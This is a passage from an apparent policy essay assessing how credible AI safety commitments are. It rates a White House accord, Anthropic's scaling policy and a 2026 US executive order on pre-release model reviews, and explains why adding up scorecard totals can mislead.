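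A written policy alone may not show whether outsiders would notice a breach. The Institute's experts considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Sometimes even the institution can't tell whether others are respecting its limits. The Institute reports that Dario Amodei was pressed on Claude's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

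The questions about past costs and past behaviour overlap, but a company can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it may have spent heavily on the promise being judged but abandoned others.

### Three promises compared

The White House accord and Anthropic's scaling policy are promises by companies. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, the executive order that Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is a useful example of a promise by a government. Under it, the government set up a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models before their release. PPC Land, a trade news site, describes this as reviving the safety review that Trump had abolished 17 months earlier.

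A draft of Trump's AI executive order would have given the government 90 days to review each model. Trump was due to sign it in late May but delayed after the industry objected. Under the final order, the government asks for only about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The administration also kept the framework for the reviews confidential. In a September letter on the website of the policy group ARI (2026), a coalition of advocates urged Trump to publish it.

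| Question | White House accord | Anthropic's scaling policy | Executive order on model reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it precise enough to break? | Weak: companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for completing an audit | Good for keeping current safeguards, weak for delaying a dangerous model | Weak: agencies have some deadlines, but the review framework is confidential |
| Can someone inside enforce it? | Weak: each company should have a board committee, but its power to stop a release is untested | Weak: the chief executive and one officer usually decide before the board hears | Weak: the president can direct agencies, but companies may decline a review |
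| What has it already cost? | None: signing was free | Good: the safeguards took work across the company and blocked some legitimate customers | Weak: reviews take staff time, but the government shortened them after industry objections |
| Would outsiders notice a breach? | Weak: they could spot a missing auditor but not a poor audit | Weak: Anthropic disclosed the gap in its classifiers itself, after it had lasted eleven months | None: outsiders can't check the reviews against a framework they can't read |
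| What would a breach cost? | Weak: bad publicity, and perhaps stricter rules | Weak: dropping the promise to pause did little visible harm to the business | Weak: critics could embarrass the president, but nobody could fine him |
| Who can change it, and how fast? | None: it is nonbinding, so a company could simply stop complying | Weak: the board can change it without notice, though Anthropic publishes its reasons | None: a president can revoke an order in a day |
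| What happened last time? | None for the group: the six companies have very different records | Mixed: Anthropic refused the Pentagon but dropped its promise to pause | Mixed: the government suspended a new model in 2026 but had abolished the earlier review in 2025 |

The accord rates poorly partly because it is new, and its legal status could still change. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. If it did so and attached large penalties, the accord would rate much better on the consequences of a breach and on how easily a company could withdraw.

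How much to trust Anthropic depends on which of its promises matters to you. A hospital worried that customers might misuse today's models has some reason for confidence, because the company has paid for safeguards against misuse and promised to keep them. Someone worried that Anthropic will train a model it can't control has much less reason for confidence. Williams and Freund note that the yearly outside review checks compliance only with the main procedural commitments in the company's policy, so a reckless decision could still pass.

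The American government's record is the hardest to interpret. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. An administration that wants America to lead in AI gives something up when it blocks an American model, so this is some evidence that it will act. But the department used export controls rather than the new reviews, and the government was already fighting Anthropic in court. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model, so the dispute is less likely to be the whole explanation.

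Fortune (2026) reported that Mark Warner, a senior Democratic senator, welcomed the June order but complained that the administration was redoing work it had hastily dismantled. The previous reviews ended quickly, which gives developers a reason for caution in building their plans around the new ones.

### Objections to the questions

Institutions will try to look good on any test they know about. A company that had read these questions could write precise promises about trivial matters, set up a committee that never disagrees with anyone, and publicise one refusal that involved little sacrifice. SaferAI's ratings may already reflect some of this behaviour. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers got the best score. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they are under less pressure to carry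 them out.

Some commitments made for show are still useful, since a contract binds a company even if it signed only to impress people. Show is a bigger problem when outsiders judge a company by how precise its promises are or what it has sacrificed in the past, because the company chooses which promises to write down and which refusals to talk about. Outsiders can partly avoid this by starting with the danger that worries them most, then looking for a promise about it. They can also give more weight to evidence the company didn't choose to release, such as court records.

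A costly act can also be unwise. Suppose a company promises to test every software update for six months, including urgent security fixes. It keeps its promise at great expense, and thieves steal a model by exploiting a flaw the company could have repaired in a day. The company would do well on several of the seven questions even though its promise had made the world more dangerous.

The questions test whether an institution will keep a promise, so people have to judge separately whether the promise is a good one. Alaga and colleagues likewise grade a framework's effectiveness separately from the company's adherence to it. For example, someone who finds the collective action argument convincing can think Anthropic was right to drop its promise to pause and still rely less on the company's next promise.

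Perhaps the most serious objection to these criteria is that small or secretive institutions may be sincere and still do badly on them. A start-up with ten employees can't afford an independent auditor or staff a board committee, and any company has good reason to keep some security measures secret. Stelling and colleagues accept that their method may underrate companies with strong internal practices but little documentation.

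An institution's silence should count against it more when it could easily have provided evidence of its commitment. Suppose you think a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and then learn that it has published no outside audit. If it is a large developer, you might expect 80% of sincere large developers to publish one, but only 20% of insincere ones. The chance that it is sincere then falls from 50% to 20%. If it is a tiny start-up, perhaps 10% of sincere start-ups and 1% of insincere ones would publish an audit, so the chance falls only to about 48%.

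Small institutions can also offer cheaper evidence. A start-up could give a major customer the contractual right to inspect its test records, or place a deposit with a third party. A secretive one could admit a single trusted inspector who publishes only a verdict. If an institution does none of these things, outsiders shouldn't rely on its promise for anything important, though it may still be honest.

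### Why a total score would mislead

Scoring the evidence for each criterion and adding up the points can hide a fatal weakness. Suppose graders score two frameworks out of 10 on effectiveness, adherence and assurance, the three categories Alaga and colleagues use. One gets 9, 9 and 1, and the other gets 6 for each. The first has the higher total, 19 to 18, even though its 1 for assurance means outsiders have almost no way to check whether the company follows it.

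Alaga and colleagues recommend against a single overall grade, partly for this reason. For anyone who still wants one, they suggest multiplying the category scores, which gives the first framework 81 and the second 216. Their formula also multiplies each score by a weight, but the weights are the same for every framework, so they can't change the ranking. Multiplying suits factors that are useless without each other, such as the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty.

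But some strengths can make up for the lack of others. A company that has never sacrificed anything can still make a believable promise if it faces a large and nearly certain legal penalty for breaking it. Multiplying the scores would give that company a total of zero because it has no record of sacrifice. A formula that handled both cases would need to reflect how the answers interact for each promise, and reading the answers directly would be simpler.

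Totals also make small differences look meaningful. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave them 5% and 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the frameworks, while other assessments also cover work such as safety research. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which proposes a way to score countries' AI rules, recommends ignoring small gaps until researchers have measured how far raters agree and tried different weights. Researchers should measure agreement before the raters discuss their scores, since discussion tends to bring the scores closer together.

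People also need to know different things about a promise. An engineer deciding whether to join a company may care most about what it did the last time safety was expensive. A regulator deciding how often to inspect the company needs to know whether anyone would notice if it broke its promise. A single total score could reassure both of them when only one has good reason to be reassured.
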